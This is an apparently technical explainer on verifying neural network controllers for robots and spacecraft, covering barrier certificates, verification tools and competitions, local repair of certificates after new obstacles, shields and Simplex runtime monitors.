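Suppose a robot drives along a corridor, and x is its distance in metres to the right of the centre line (negative on the left). It starts within 0.5 m of the line and hits a wall if x reaches 1 or −1. Once a second, the controller moves it sideways by π(x), so its next position is x + π(x). The network has learned to halve the distance, which means that π(x) = −x/2. The candidate certificate is B(x) = |x| − 0.8, which is at most −0.3 on the starting states and at least 0.2 at the walls, as conditions 1 and 2 require. With λ = 0.5, condition 3 becomes

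g(x) = B(x + π(x)) − 0.5·B(x) ≤ 0 for every x between −1 and 1.

The verifier needs a *Lipschitz constant* for g, a number L such that the values of g at any two states differ by at most L times the distance between those states. It can get one by combining the constants of g's parts. The network's output π(x) changes by at most 0.5 per metre, so x + π(x) changes by at most 1.5 per metre. B changes by at most 1 per metre, so B(x + π(x)) also changes by at most 1.5 per metre. The term 0.5·B(x) adds at most another 0.5, which gives L = 2.

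Dividing the corridor's width into four cells of 0.5 m puts every state within 0.25 m of a cell's centre, so g can exceed its value at that centre by at most 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The check succeeds only if g is −0.5 or less at every centre. It is −0.4 at each, so the check fails. With eight cells of 0.25 m, g only needs to be −0.25 or less at each centre, so −0.4 is low enough, and eight calculations prove condition 3 for every state between the walls.

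The four-cell check failed although the condition was true. The value of g is −0.4 everywhere, but the estimate L = 2 doesn't account for the changes in g's two terms cancelling out. *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2022) also checks a stricter condition at grid points, for systems with random disturbances. Lv and colleagues also reduce their conditions to a finite grid, assuming that the dynamics, controller and certificate all have Lipschitz constants and that the state space is bounded.

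When a cell fails, the verifier can divide it further. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024), the verifier then checks only the new cells. If a grid point itself clearly violates the condition, a finer grid will not help, so the verifier returns the point to the learner.

A network whose output can change abruptly needs a much finer grid. If the network's own constant were 20 instead of 0.5, L would be 21.5 and the same check would need 54 cells. The number of state variables affects the size of the grid even more. With eight cells per variable, the grid has 262,144 cells for six variables and about 69 billion for twelve.

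### Bounds and solvers

*Bound propagation* works out the range of outputs that a network can produce for a whole cell of inputs. Most of the networks here consist of *ReLU* neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Two of them are enough for the corridor controller:

π(x) = −½·ReLU(x) + ½·ReLU(−x)

For the cell from 0.25 to 0.5, ReLU(x) lies between 0.25 and 0.5 and ReLU(−x) is zero, so π(x) lies between −0.25 and −0.125. Adding the ranges of x and π(x) puts the next position between 0 and 0.375. The true range is 0.125 to 0.25. The calculation combined the smallest x with the largest movement to the left, which happens only at the largest x.

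*Linear* bound propagation avoids this error by carrying formulas in x through the network instead of plain numbers. In this cell it gives π(x) = −x/2 exactly, so the next position is x/2 and the range is exact. The bounds can become inexact when a neuron's input may be either positive or negative. If the input z lies between −1 and 1, the best straight line above ReLU(z) is (z + 1)/2, which allows an output of 0.5 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. The verifier can then split the case into z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0, since the neuron is linear in each. Repeated splitting is called *branch and bound*.

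For continuous-time systems, the barrier condition also involves the slope of B. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) extended linear bounds to these slopes and to activation functions other than ReLU, and verified larger certificate networks than earlier solver-based tools could.

A *solver* searches directly for a violation. It splits each ReLU neuron into two cases: the input is positive and the output equals it, or the input is negative and the output is zero. If the solver finds a state and a combination of cases in which a condition fails, it has found a counterexample. If it rules out every combination, the condition holds. Solvers give exact answers for ReLU networks, but the number of combinations can double with every neuron. The 2022 survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*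 reported that tools based on mixed-integer programming solvers seemed limited to networks with fewer than 200 neurons.

### Following all possible futures

*Forward reachability* checks safety up to a chosen time without a certificate. It begins with the set of all possible initial states and, at each time step, encloses all the states the system could reach next. If no enclosure touches the unsafe set, the system is safe up to the chosen time. If one does, the system may be unsafe or the enclosure may be too large.

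The corridor robot's enclosure grows by half at every step, even though the controller halves the robot's actual distance from the centre line. The starting positions run from −0.5 to 0.5, so π(x) lies between −0.25 and 0.25. Adding the two ranges, as before, puts the next position between −0.75 and 0.75. After another step, the enclosure runs from −1.125 to 1.125 and includes both walls, while the real robot is within 0.125 m of the centre line.

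Linear bounds solve the problem in this example if the starting set is split at x = 0. In general, though, curved dynamics and curved network outputs don't fit exactly into any simple shape, so each step adds some error, and the next step starts from a set that is already too large. In *Verification in the Loop*, for example, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) replace the neural controller with a polynomial plus an error bound, and treat the error as a disturbance at every step. Splitting the starting set into small pieces reduces the errors, but the number of pieces grows with the number of state variables, as it does with a grid.

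### A spacecraft that has to dock

By 2024, the learner and verifier loop could handle a small but realistic task. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) applied it to a simulated spacecraft that has to dock with another in two dimensions. The state has two variables for position and two for velocity. The craft must stay below a speed limit that falls as it approaches, from about 0.22 m/s at 10 m to 0.2 m/s at the target.

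Testing showed that safety was harder to learn than docking. Mandal and colleagues trained controllers of several sizes and simulated 4,000 runs with each. A controller with two layers of 16 neurons docked every time but obeyed the speed limit in only 30 per cent of runs. With two layers of 64 neurons, the controller docked and obeyed the limit in every run, and with two layers of 200 it obeyed the limit in 92 per cent. Docking took at least 50 steps on average, so a solver that checked the whole sequence would have needed about 50 copies of the network, one for each step.

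They used a certificate instead, which requires checking only a single step. To prove that the craft reaches its goal as well as stays safe, the certificate's value must also fall by at least a fixed amount at every step until the craft gets there. The value can't fall forever, so the craft must reach the goal. To keep the check feasible, they used small networks, with two layers of 20 neurons for the controller and two layers of 30 for the certificate. The condition on a step uses the controller once and the certificate twice (before and after the step), for a total of 160 ReLU neurons and up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons. The Marabou solver had to rule out violations in all of these combinations, mostly in large groups.

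Even so, the standard method produced a verified certificate in only one of 25 attempts, each with a limit of 12 hours. Two changes helped:

- **Fixed values.** They set the certificate's value on goal states and unsafe states by hand, so the network had less to learn and the solver had less to check. This worked for starting positions up to 3 m from the target along each axis.
- **A chain of certificates.** They trained several pairs of controller and certificate, each of which brings the craft into the region where the next pair takes over. A chain of five covered starting positions up to 11 m away along each axis and took a little over 5.7 hours to produce.

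### What current tools can verify

ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of verification tools, has a category for neural controllers in closed loop. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools, all using forward reachability, performed on 12 benchmarks. This table gives some of the results, with the running times of the tools that succeeded.

| Benchmark | State variables | Neurons in hidden layers | Time covered | Result |
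|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s | Verified by CORA (33 s) and CROWN-Reach (58 min) |
| Airplane | 12 | Not stated | 2 s | Three tools found a violation |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 3 s | Verified (3 to 7 s) |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s | Verified (7 to 11 s) |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | Verified by CORA (7 min) and CROWN-Reach (2 min) |
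| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | Verified (2 to 33 s) |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s | Unsolved |

Twelve state variables is therefore the most that any tool here handled in closed loop. Along each axis, the drone can start up to 0.4 m from a reference point with a velocity of up to 0.4 m/s, but its angles and rotation rates must start at exactly zero. CROWN-Reach split this starting set into 1,024 pieces. A third tool, JuliaReach, could prove the result only for a starting set one hundredth as wide.

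No controller in the competition had more than about 1,000 neurons or more than five hidden layers. The tools solved essentially the same benchmarks as in 2025, although JuliaReach was faster, cutting the time for one proof from 40 minutes to 14.

The difficulty of a verification problem depends on more than its size. The docking benchmark has only four state variables, and its spacecraft obeys the same equations as the one in Mandal and colleagues' study, but it starts 70 to 106 m away along each axis and has a much larger controller. CORA's enclosures grew uncontrollably, although simulated runs looked stable. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved formula for the speed limit. JuliaReach succeeded when the range of starting speeds was half as wide. In the navigation benchmark, which has two controllers of the same size, CORA needed 412 seconds for the one trained in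 the ordinary way, on single states, and 2 seconds for the one trained on sets of states. Choosing the right training method can apparently save more time than using a faster verifier.

Tools that check a network on its own can handle much larger networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* on a competition with networks of up to 138 million parameters. A typical problem is to determine whether small changes to an image can change how the network classifies it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, using linear bounds and branch and bound on graphics processors. Vibecheck, which its developers had an AI system, Claude Code, write over two months, came second with 3,108.

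A network that behaves correctly in isolation may still steer a robot into a wall several steps later. *Vancomycert* makes this point about network verification tools in general. These tools can still check the conditions of a barrier certificate, because those conditions involve the system's state at most one step ahead. The competition's "cersyve" problems combine the dynamics, the controller and a certificate into a single network. They have two to six state variables and at most about 4,000 parameters, so the problems that include the feedback loop are again roughly as small as the ARCH-COMP systems.

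The verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted one wrong or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from the fourth-placed tool and 955 from a tool with a bug in its output. Rounding also casts doubt on results, since many verifiers calculate with exact numbers while the network runs on rounded ones. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every claim that no counterexample exists to come with a proof that a separate program could check.

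### Why larger systems are hard

Some of these limits come from the problem itself. Verifying a ReLU network is *NP-complete*, which means that a method that was always fast could be adapted to solve thousands of other problems quickly. No one has found a fast method for any of these problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

One of these problems is *3-SAT*, which is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables satisfies every clause in a set, where each clause has three parts joined by "or". A single ReLU neuron can represent a clause. For example, if 1 means true and 0 means false, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) represents the clause "a or b or not c". It outputs 1 when the clause is false (a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1) and 0 otherwise. The sum of these outputs over all clauses is zero exactly when every clause is true. With some extra neurons to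 exclude inputs between 0 and 1, deciding whether the network can output zero is equivalent to solving the original problem. VNN-COMP includes 100 networks that encode 3-SAT problems in much this way, to test the verifiers on problems with known answers.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and trained networks are often easier to verify, as the competition results suggest. But feedback makes verification harder. Wang and colleagues point out in *Verification in the Loop* that a problem similar to theirs is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems) even for linear systems, and that nobody knows whether any algorithm can always solve it. The number of state variables is a separate obstacle. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) verified controllers for six systems with branch and bound on graphics processors, and describes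 the rapid growth in computation with each added variable as an open problem. A controller that takes a camera image as input has thousands of input variables, in addition to the variables in the dynamics.

### An obstacle built into the weights

Like hand-made proofs, these checks cover every case in a fixed model, and faster computers or better bounds can't show that the model is wrong. The benchmark drone has a mass of exactly 1.4 kg, and its equations contain no wind. In the cruise-control benchmark, which all four tools verified, the car in front brakes with one fixed command, so the proofs don't cover a driver who brakes harder. An engineer could add ranges for the wind, mass and braking, but the enclosures would then widen faster.

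In the navigation benchmark, a robot has to get past an obstacle that occupies a fixed square, from 1 to 2 along each axis. The controller receives the robot's position, angle and speed, but no information about the obstacle. It avoids the square because it was trained with the obstacle there. In the train proof, an engineer could give the symbol e a new value when the end of the track moved, but this network has no such symbol for the obstacle's position. If someone puts a second obstacle in the robot's path, the controller will drive as before. The obstacle's position could be an extra input to the network, but every extra input makes verification harder, and the designer would have to decide in advance how many obstacles to allow for.

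## Why a new obstacle normally means verifying again, and how local repair avoids it

If someone adds a second obstacle to the navigation benchmark, the obvious response is to train a new controller with both obstacles in place and verify it from the beginning. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) reports that the best existing methods required this even when a change affected only a known part of the state space. There are mathematical reasons for starting over, even though a box at one end of a warehouse should make no difference at the other end, and any method that avoids starting over has to deal with them.

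### How a small change spreads through the proof

Some new obstacles require almost no new verification. Enlarging the unsafe set does not change condition 1 and makes condition 3 apply to fewer states, so an engineer only has to check condition 2 on the new unsafe states. Suppose someone leans a board against the corridor wall, making every position from 19.5 m onwards unsafe. The old certificate, B(p, v) = max(0, p + v²/4 − 19), is at least 0.5 at all those positions, so the old proof still holds.

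The box at 6 m, however, forces the engineer to change the controller, because no function B can satisfy all the conditions under the old one. The old controller brings the robot to the 6 m mark at 4 m/s, and B now has to be positive there. A tenth of a second earlier, the robot was at 5.6 m. Condition 3 doesn't allow B to go from non-positive to positive, so B has to be positive at 5.6 m as well, then at 5.2 m, and so on back to the starting state, 15 steps before the 6 m mark. But condition 1 requires B to be zero or negative at the starting state.

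Changing a neural controller in one place usually changes it in others, because the same weights determine the action in many states. The controller that steered a robot towards the centre line of a corridor was

π(x) = −½·ReLU(x) + ½·ReLU(−x)

Suppose a post now stands on the centre line a little farther along, and retraining changes the weight from −½ to −3.5. A robot 0.1 m to the right of the line moves 0.35 m to the left and clears the post. But the same weight applies everywhere to the right of the line, so a robot that starts 0.5 m to the right moves 1.75 m to the left and hits the left wall. Larger networks have more weights to adjust and rarely fail this badly, but the engineer still has to repeat the check of condition 3 for every state, because the old check used the old weights.

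*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of this re-verification by computing a region of weight settings in which every network meets a given specification. An update that stays inside the region needs no new check against that specification, whatever data or training method produced it. The network can therefore learn something new and still meet the old requirements, but the region may contain no network that also avoids the new obstacle. The paper tests the method on learning a series of tasks and on fine-tuning large pretrained models, which are easier cases than a controller in a feedback loop.

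If the network stays the same and only the query changes, a solver can reuse some of its earlier results. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) stores "conflicts", combinations of neuron cases that the solver has ruled out. A combination that is impossible for one set of states is also impossible for any part of that set, so the solver can skip it when checking that part. This reduces the computation needed for repeated checks but doesn't provide a controller that avoids the box.

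### Two safe detours that cannot be combined

Verifying the controller for each obstacle separately doesn't show that it can handle the obstacles together. Suppose a corridor is 2 m wide, with x running from −1 m at the left wall to 1 m at the right wall. A crate covers everything from x = −0.2 m to the right wall, so the robot can pass it on the left. A pallet covers everything from the left wall to x = 0.2 m, so the robot can pass it on the right. If both stand at the same distance along the corridor, they block it completely and the robot can't get past.

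The conflict also shows up in the controller's choice of action. Let the robot be on the centre line with time for one sideways movement u, where positive means to the right. The crate requires u ≤ −0.2 and the pallet requires u ≥ 0.2, which can be written as

−0.2 − u ≥ 0 and −0.2 + u ≥ 0

Adding the two inequalities cancels u and leaves −0.4 ≥ 0, which is false, so no action satisfies both. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) gives the general test for constraints of this form. One action can satisfy them all exactly when no combination with positive weights cancels the action and leaves a contradiction. *SafeSpace* (2026) sets a similar condition for merging several barrier functions into one valid function. In every state the merged function accepts, a single permitted action must satisfy all the relevant constraints.

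If the robot still has room to stop, the crate and the pallet only prevent it from finishing its journey. If it is already too close to stop, it will crash, although it could have steered past either one alone. Anyone who adds an obstacle therefore has to check it together with at least the existing obstacles near enough to affect the same decision.

### A new certificate for one region

Lv and colleagues try to limit the work to the neighbourhood of the new obstacle. They have in mind machines such as mining and inspection robots, which repeatedly travel the same routes through surroundings that rarely change. Changes there tend to last, so it can be worth spending some time on a repair that all later journeys can use.

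The method draws a box, the *repair region*, around the obstacle. By default, the box extends beyond the obstacle on each side by twice the obstacle's size, so an obstacle that spans 2 to 3 along an axis gets a repair region that spans 0 to 5. A new controller π_new and a new certificate B_new take over inside the region, while the old controller π and the old certificate B stay in use outside it. B_new has to meet the usual three conditions within the region, but the new obstacle is the unsafe set, a separate constant λ′ replaces λ, and the states in which the system can enter the region replace the starting states.

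The method finds these entry states by forward reachability. Because the definition includes entries at any time, the enclosures must eventually stop growing for the guarantee to hold forever.

The complete certificate V equals B outside the region and α·B_new inside it, where α is a positive number chosen to help the two pieces fit together at the border. Multiplying a certificate by a positive number doesn't change its sign anywhere, so α·B_new is as good a certificate as B_new.

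### Fitting the two certificates together

B and B_new come from different calculations, so their values have no natural relation to each other. When the system crosses the border, condition 3 compares a value of one with a value of the other. Lv and colleagues require two inequalities, which use the worst values over all possible crossings:

- **Entry:** α × (largest B_new just after entry) ≤ λ × (smallest B just before entry)
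- **Exit:** (largest B just after exit) ≤ α × λ′ × (smallest B_new just before exit)

Suppose λ and λ′ are both 0.9. The smallest value of B just before entry is −2, and the largest value of B_new just after entry is −0.5. The entry condition is then −0.5α ≤ −1.8, so α must be at least 3.6. The smallest value of B_new just before exit is −0.3, and the largest value of B just after exit is −1. The exit condition is then −1 ≤ −0.27α, so α can be at most about 3.7. Setting α to 3.65 satisfies both conditions, so the repaired system has a proof.

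If the smallest value before exit is −0.4 instead of −0.3, the exit condition becomes −1 ≤ −0.36α, which limits α to about 2.8. The entry condition still requires α to be at least 3.6, so no α satisfies both conditions and the verification fails.

This is odd, because a more negative value normally means the system is farther from danger. The two inequalities are stricter than safety requires, since the original induction only needs V to be zero or negative after every step. Condition 1 for B_new already ensures this on entry. On exit, B is at most −1 in this example, and outside the region the old proof works from any state where B is zero or negative. So the system in the failed example is safe. A test that checked only signs would accept it and wouldn't need α. The published test never accepts an unsafe repair, but it can reject a sound one and cause unnecessary retraining.

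### Three stages of repair

To find B_new, the method starts from a *template*, an earlier certificate and its controller. The template is the original pair for the first new obstacle and, by default, the pair from the previous repair for each later one. The method then tries up to three stages, starting with the one that needs the least computation.

**Stage I** changes only the last layer of the certificate network. The earlier layers turn a state x into a list of numbers φ(x), called features, and the last layer sums them with weights w, so B_new(x) = w·φ(x). The method first shifts and stretches the repair region to match the template's region, so that the old features apply there. With the controller fixed, the features before and after each step are known numbers, so all three conditions become linear inequalities in w.

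For example, suppose there are two features, λ′ is 0.9, and every condition must hold with a margin of 0.1. An entry state with features (1, 0.2) gives w₁ + 0.2w₂ ≤ −0.1. An obstacle state with features (0.3, 1) gives 0.3w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0.1. A step from features (0.8, 0.3) to features (0.9, 0.2) gives 0.18w₁ − 0.07w₂ ≤ −0.1. The weights w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 2 satisfy all three inequalities.

A real repair has one such inequality for each point of a grid, with margins large enough to cover the states between the points, as in the previous section. Stage I finds the weights that minimise the total amount by which the inequalities fail. It does this by solving a *linear program*, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly. If the total is zero, Stage I has succeeded. Otherwise, no last layer within the permitted limits can meet the conditions on that grid with that controller.

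**Stage II** also changes the controller. This makes the problem nonlinear, because the features after a step now depend on the controller's weights in a complicated way. The method alternates between solving the linear program and adjusting the controller to reduce the remaining total. It stops when the total reaches zero or time runs out.

**Stage III** trains a new controller and certificate from scratch, but only for the repair region.

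Stage I can't succeed if the controller it starts with drives into the obstacle, because a valid certificate would prove that the controller avoids it. This may be why Stage I failed for the first obstacle on all four of the paper's benchmarks. For later obstacles, the template was usually a repaired pair, whose controller had already been trained to avoid an obstacle, and Stage I was enough for 15 of the 16.

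### Results on four benchmarks

Lv and colleagues tested the method on two small mathematical systems called B1 and B2, a car that has to climb out of a valley, and a pendulum. They added five randomly placed obstacles to each, one at a time, and compared the repair with retraining the whole controller and certificate. The times below are in seconds and include verification.

| Benchmark | Original certificate | Repair for first obstacle | Repair for each later obstacle | Full retraining for first obstacle |
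|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 617 | 68 | 14 to 15 | 1,516 |
| B2 | 685 | 50 | 11 to 54 | 1,310 |
| Mountain car | 796 | 322 | 28 to 29 | 1,114 |
| Pendulum | 1,260 | 932 | 83 to 86 | Failed |

The repair succeeded in all 20 cases, with a median time of 29 seconds and a mean of 99. Full retraining succeeded in only three. In the other 17, including every case with more than one new obstacle, it had produced no verified result after 7,200 seconds. The result held when Lv and colleagues repeated the retraining 20 times per case at each of three learning rates (the size of each training step). Only the same three cases succeeded, and only at the lowest rate.

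The paper's headline figure is that repair is on average 17.3 times as fast as retraining in the three cases where retraining succeeded. The ratios are about 22 for B1, 26 for B2 and 3.5 for the mountain car, where the repair had to go to Stage III. Dividing total retraining time by total repair time gives a ratio of about nine. The average excludes the 17 cases in which retraining produced nothing, which are a stronger argument for repair than the speedup.

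Most of the benefit seems to come from working on a small region, which makes the problem solvable. Lv and colleagues also timed local retraining from scratch for all 20 obstacles. It worked every time and took between 173 and 715 seconds. Reusing the old certificate reduced a typical repair on B1 from a little over 200 seconds to about 14.

The region must not be too small or too large. When Lv and colleagues shrank the margin around the third obstacle to 0.6 times the default, every stage failed on every benchmark. At 1.4 times the default, the mountain car and the pendulum needed Stage III, which took 403 and 863 seconds. The corridor robot shows why a small region can fail. If its region began 3 m before the box, the robot would enter at 4 m/s and need 4 m to stop, so no controller could prevent a collision. A large region takes more computation because the certificate has to be right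 at more grid points.

The choice of template mattered too. When the original certificate was the template every time, Stages I and II failed for all five obstacles on both the mountain car and the pendulum. But on B1 and B2, Stage I succeeded with the original template for the third, fourth and fifth obstacles. Some of the fast repairs were easier than they look. Stage I doesn't change the controller, so the original controller was probably avoiding those obstacles already, and only the proof needed repair.

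After five obstacles, the repaired controllers received 16.2 per cent less reward on average than the original ones. Some loss is unavoidable, because a detour takes longer than a direct route.

### What the repair takes for granted

The perception system must first describe the obstacle as a box or a set of boxes, and the measured times don't include this step. The dynamics must also be known and unchanged. Lv and colleagues say they don't address errors in perception, the model or the estimated state, and suggest enlarging the obstacle wherever such errors have known bounds. The method therefore handles only one of the four departures from the model, new unsafe regions.

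Local repair also avoids the problem of the crate and the pallet rather than solving it, because the proof for several obstacles assumes that the system never steps directly from one repair region into another. If obstacles overlap, are adjacent or affect each other, Lv and colleagues advise treating them as one larger obstacle. With the default margin, two obstacles, each 1 m wide, have overlapping regions if they are less than 4 m apart. A repair region also must not contain any of the old unsafe states. In the 2 m corridor, a box half a metre wide would have a default region 2.5 m wide, which includes both walls. The engineer would have to trim the region, which would leave the controller less room to turn. The method therefore suits a few separate obstacles in open space better than a cluttered corridor.

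The four systems in the experiments were small. Each appears to have two state variables, compared with 12 for the drone in the previous section. Lv and colleagues don't state the number, but *POLAR-Express* (2023), which describes the reachability tool they cite, lists two each for Benchmark 1, Benchmark 2 and a version of the mountain car. Benchmark 1 is probably the same system as B1, which *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024), an earlier paper with some of the same authors, describes as a common test for verification tools. The fourth system is a pendulum, whose state is its angle and its rate of rotation.

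That matters because the repair also relies on a grid. In two dimensions, a region five times as wide as the obstacle has 25 times its area. In six dimensions it has more than 15,000 times the volume, and in twelve about 244 million times. A repair over such a large region is no longer really local, and nobody has yet shown that the method works at that size.

The repair also takes time, and something else has to keep the robot safe in the meantime. At 4 m/s, the corridor robot would cover 44 m during the fastest repair and 3.7 km during the slowest, based on repair times from a workstation with a 32-core processor and a graphics card. If the box is 6 m away and the robot detects it at once, a backup controller can brake to a halt, and the robot can wait there for its new certificate. An aircraft would instead have to fly a holding circle clear of the new obstacle. If the robot is already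 inside the repair region when the obstacle appears, the new proof may not cover its current state, because the proof applies only to systems that enter the region from outside.

### The comparison with a shield

A shield is the natural alternative because it can respond to an obstacle immediately. Lv and colleagues compared their method with dynamic model predictive shielding, which Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Before each action, this shield uses simulation to check whether a backup controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If not, it looks a few steps ahead to find a better action.

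Both methods ran 200 times on each benchmark with one, two and three new obstacles. The repaired systems succeeded in every run. The shield succeeded in every run in ten of the twelve settings. In the other two, both with three obstacles, it succeeded in 99 per cent of runs on B2 and 97 per cent on B1. On B1, the shield intervened 1,354 times and used 573 seconds of computing time, compared with 96 seconds for the three repairs.

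The 97 per cent figure means that six runs out of 200 failed, which is surprising for a method with a safety proof. Lv and colleagues don't say what went wrong, and they define the success rate only as the percentage of successful runs. The shield may have kept the system safe but stuck. Banerjee and colleagues describe this weakness in earlier shields, whose backup controllers often stop in front of the obstacle. Some runs may also have begun in states from which the backup controller couldn't recover. Neither explanation would contradict the proof, because the shield's guarantee assumes a recoverable start and a perfect model without randomness. A software error is also possible. Because the cause is unknown, the failures don't show that shields are less safe than repaired certificates.

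The difference in computing time depends heavily on the software. On B1 with three obstacles, the shield used about 0.42 seconds per intervention. Banerjee and colleagues report about 0.4 seconds for each step that needs planning. They used unoptimised Python on a single processor core, and expect the planner to run much faster in a faster language and on more cores. If it ran ten times as fast, the shield's total on B1 would fall to about 57 seconds, less than the 96 seconds for repair.

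Judging by the shield's computation per run, even with the slow planner, repair probably takes less computation overall only after 33 to 180 runs, depending on the benchmark and the number of obstacles. A shield is therefore better for a box that someone will remove in an hour, while repair is better for a rockfall that will remain in a mine tunnel for months. In the second case, a shield could protect the robot until the repair is ready. Lv and colleagues make much the same distinction and claim an advantage for repair only when changes are lasting and local.

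### Reusing a certificate when the dynamics change

A repair requires knowing how the machine will behave near the obstacle, and nobody may know this if someone spills water or oil on part of the floor. Lutz and colleagues show that an old certificate can still be useful in that case if the engineer accepts a weaker guarantee. Their method changes neither the controller nor the certificate.

For systems with random disturbances, the claim is that, with probability at least ρ, the robot reaches its target without entering an unsafe state. The certificate C gives each state a non-negative number, which is at most 1 on starting states and at least 1/(1 − ρ) on unsafe states. Until the robot reaches its target, C must fall on average at every step, except where it is already 1/(1 − ρ) or more. A quantity that is never negative, starts at 1 or less and doesn't grow on average has at most a one-in-k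 chance of ever reaching k. So if ρ is 0.88, unsafe states have a value of at least 8.33, and the robot's chance of reaching one is at most 0.12.

In the paper's main example, a robot must get from room 4 to room 5 of a nine-room warehouse, and the certificate guarantees a probability of 0.88. Then an obstacle appears in room 2, which isn't on the way, and the engineer declares the whole room unsafe. Suppose the smallest value of C in room 2 is 3.33. The robot's chance of ever reaching a state where C is at least that high is at most 1/3.33, or 0.3. C is higher still at the walls, so this bound covers them too. The robot therefore has a probability of at least 0.70 of reaching room 5 without touching a wall or entering room 2. In general, if m is the smallest value of C in the changed area, the new guarantee is the lower of 1 − 1/m and the old guarantee ρ. If m is less than 1, no guarantee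 is left.

Any visit to room 2 counts as a failure in this calculation, so the result is the same whether the change there is an obstacle, a wet floor or something that makes the robot's motors fail. The engineer only has to know which area is affected and be right that nothing else has changed.

The only new computation is finding m, which bound propagation can do. Lutz and colleagues tested 63 combinations of task and changed room. Training and verifying a new certificate took 919 seconds on average, and their method reduced that time by three orders of magnitude. The engineer also learns how much of the guarantee the quick method has lost, which can show that a longer calculation is worth doing.

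For longer journeys, the robot follows a chain of controllers, each with its own certificate, and the guarantee for the whole journey is the product of their guarantees. The robot's original route from room 0 to room 8 went through room 2, and its guarantee fell to zero after a spill there. The method then found another route with guarantees of 0.88, 0.84, 0.75 and 0.62 for its four legs, or about 0.34 overall. Averaged over seven positions of the changed room, the method's guarantee for the whole journey was 0.38, compared with 0.20 for new certificates trained from scratch and 0.42 for the slower method of refining the old certificates. These are lower limits, and the robot may do much better in practice, but a guarantee of 0.38 is far too weak for a machine that works near people.

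If the dynamics may have changed anywhere, there is no unaffected area to rely on. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) considers systems whose equations are unknown but which can be run and observed. A monitor checks each run for unsafe states and for violations of the certificate's conditions, so it can often raise a warning before the system reaches an unsafe state. The states where a condition fails become new training data for both the controller and the certificate, and monitoring and retraining repeat until the monitor finds no more violations.

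This is the learner-verifier loop from the previous section, except that the verifier is replaced by a monitor that checks only the states the system visits. The method made the controllers safer in tests on two control tasks, but Yu and colleagues acknowledge that without further assumptions about the dynamics, it can't guarantee that the repaired certificate is correct.

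## Monitors and backup controllers that act during operation

The fastest repair in the previous section took 11 seconds, but the corridor robot can hit a box after 1.5 seconds, so something simpler has to keep the robot safe until the repair is done. Many such designs build on the *Simplex architecture*, which researchers proposed in the 1990s as a way to upgrade control software safely while a machine is running.

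### Switching while the backup can still help

A Simplex system has an unverified main controller, a verified backup controller and a switching rule. Before each action, the rule predicts the state that the main controller's action would lead to. If the backup could keep the system safe from that state onward, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup acts.

This design is sound if the backup can still keep the machine safe whenever it takes over. Let S be the set of states from which the backup, left in control, keeps the machine out of the unsafe set, and suppose the machine starts in S. The rule permits only actions that lead to another state in S. If the rule refuses an action, the backup acts from a state in S, so the next state is also in S. By induction, the machine never leaves S, whatever the main controller proposes.

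For the corridor robot, the backup is full braking. Suppose the brakes take hold half a second after the decision to switch. At 4 m/s the robot covers 2 m in that time, so it needs 6 m to stop instead of 4 m. If the box is 5 m away when the rule switches, the robot has only 3 m left when it starts to brake, and it hits the box at 2 m/s. A rule that ignored the delay would have classed the 5 m gap as safe. The rule must also allow for the time until the next decision. If it runs ten times a second, it must switch whenever the gap is below 6.4 m, because the robot covers 0.4 m between decisions.

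The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that guarantees derived for continuous time don't automatically hold under sampling and delay, and that slow perception can invalidate them.

The design's main attraction is that the induction makes no assumption about the main controller. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can change that controller without repeating the safety verification, and that verification gets no harder as the controller grows more complex. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), a draft paper, argues that nobody had precisely stated the conditions under which this holds, and that one widely used way of certifying such systems violates them. This could happen, for example, if engineers tune the alarm threshold on data from one controller, because the threshold may be wrong for the next one.

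The backup, the monitor and the switch also need verification, a problem Hobbs and colleagues sum up as "who checks the checker?" Designers usually keep these parts simple enough to verify thoroughly. *A Safety Fallback Controller for Improved Collision Avoidance* (Genin, Dietrich and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach for a one-fifth-scale vehicle that drives among pedestrians and other vehicles. The vehicle's main controller combines progress, smoothness and distance to obstacles into a single score, so it sometimes accepts a thin safety margin to make more progress. In demanding simulations, the verified backup significantly reduced the number of collisions.

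### Stored regions, simulated escapes and gentler braking

The switching rule has to determine whether a state is in S. In what Hobbs and colleagues call an *explicit* design, engineers work out a safe region beforehand and store it, so the computer only checks whether the predicted state is inside. An *implicit* design, such as the shield in the previous section, simulates the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state. The state passes if the simulated machine breaks no rule and ends somewhere known to be safe. For a spacecraft near another, that safe place can be an elliptical path around the other craft that needs no thrust.

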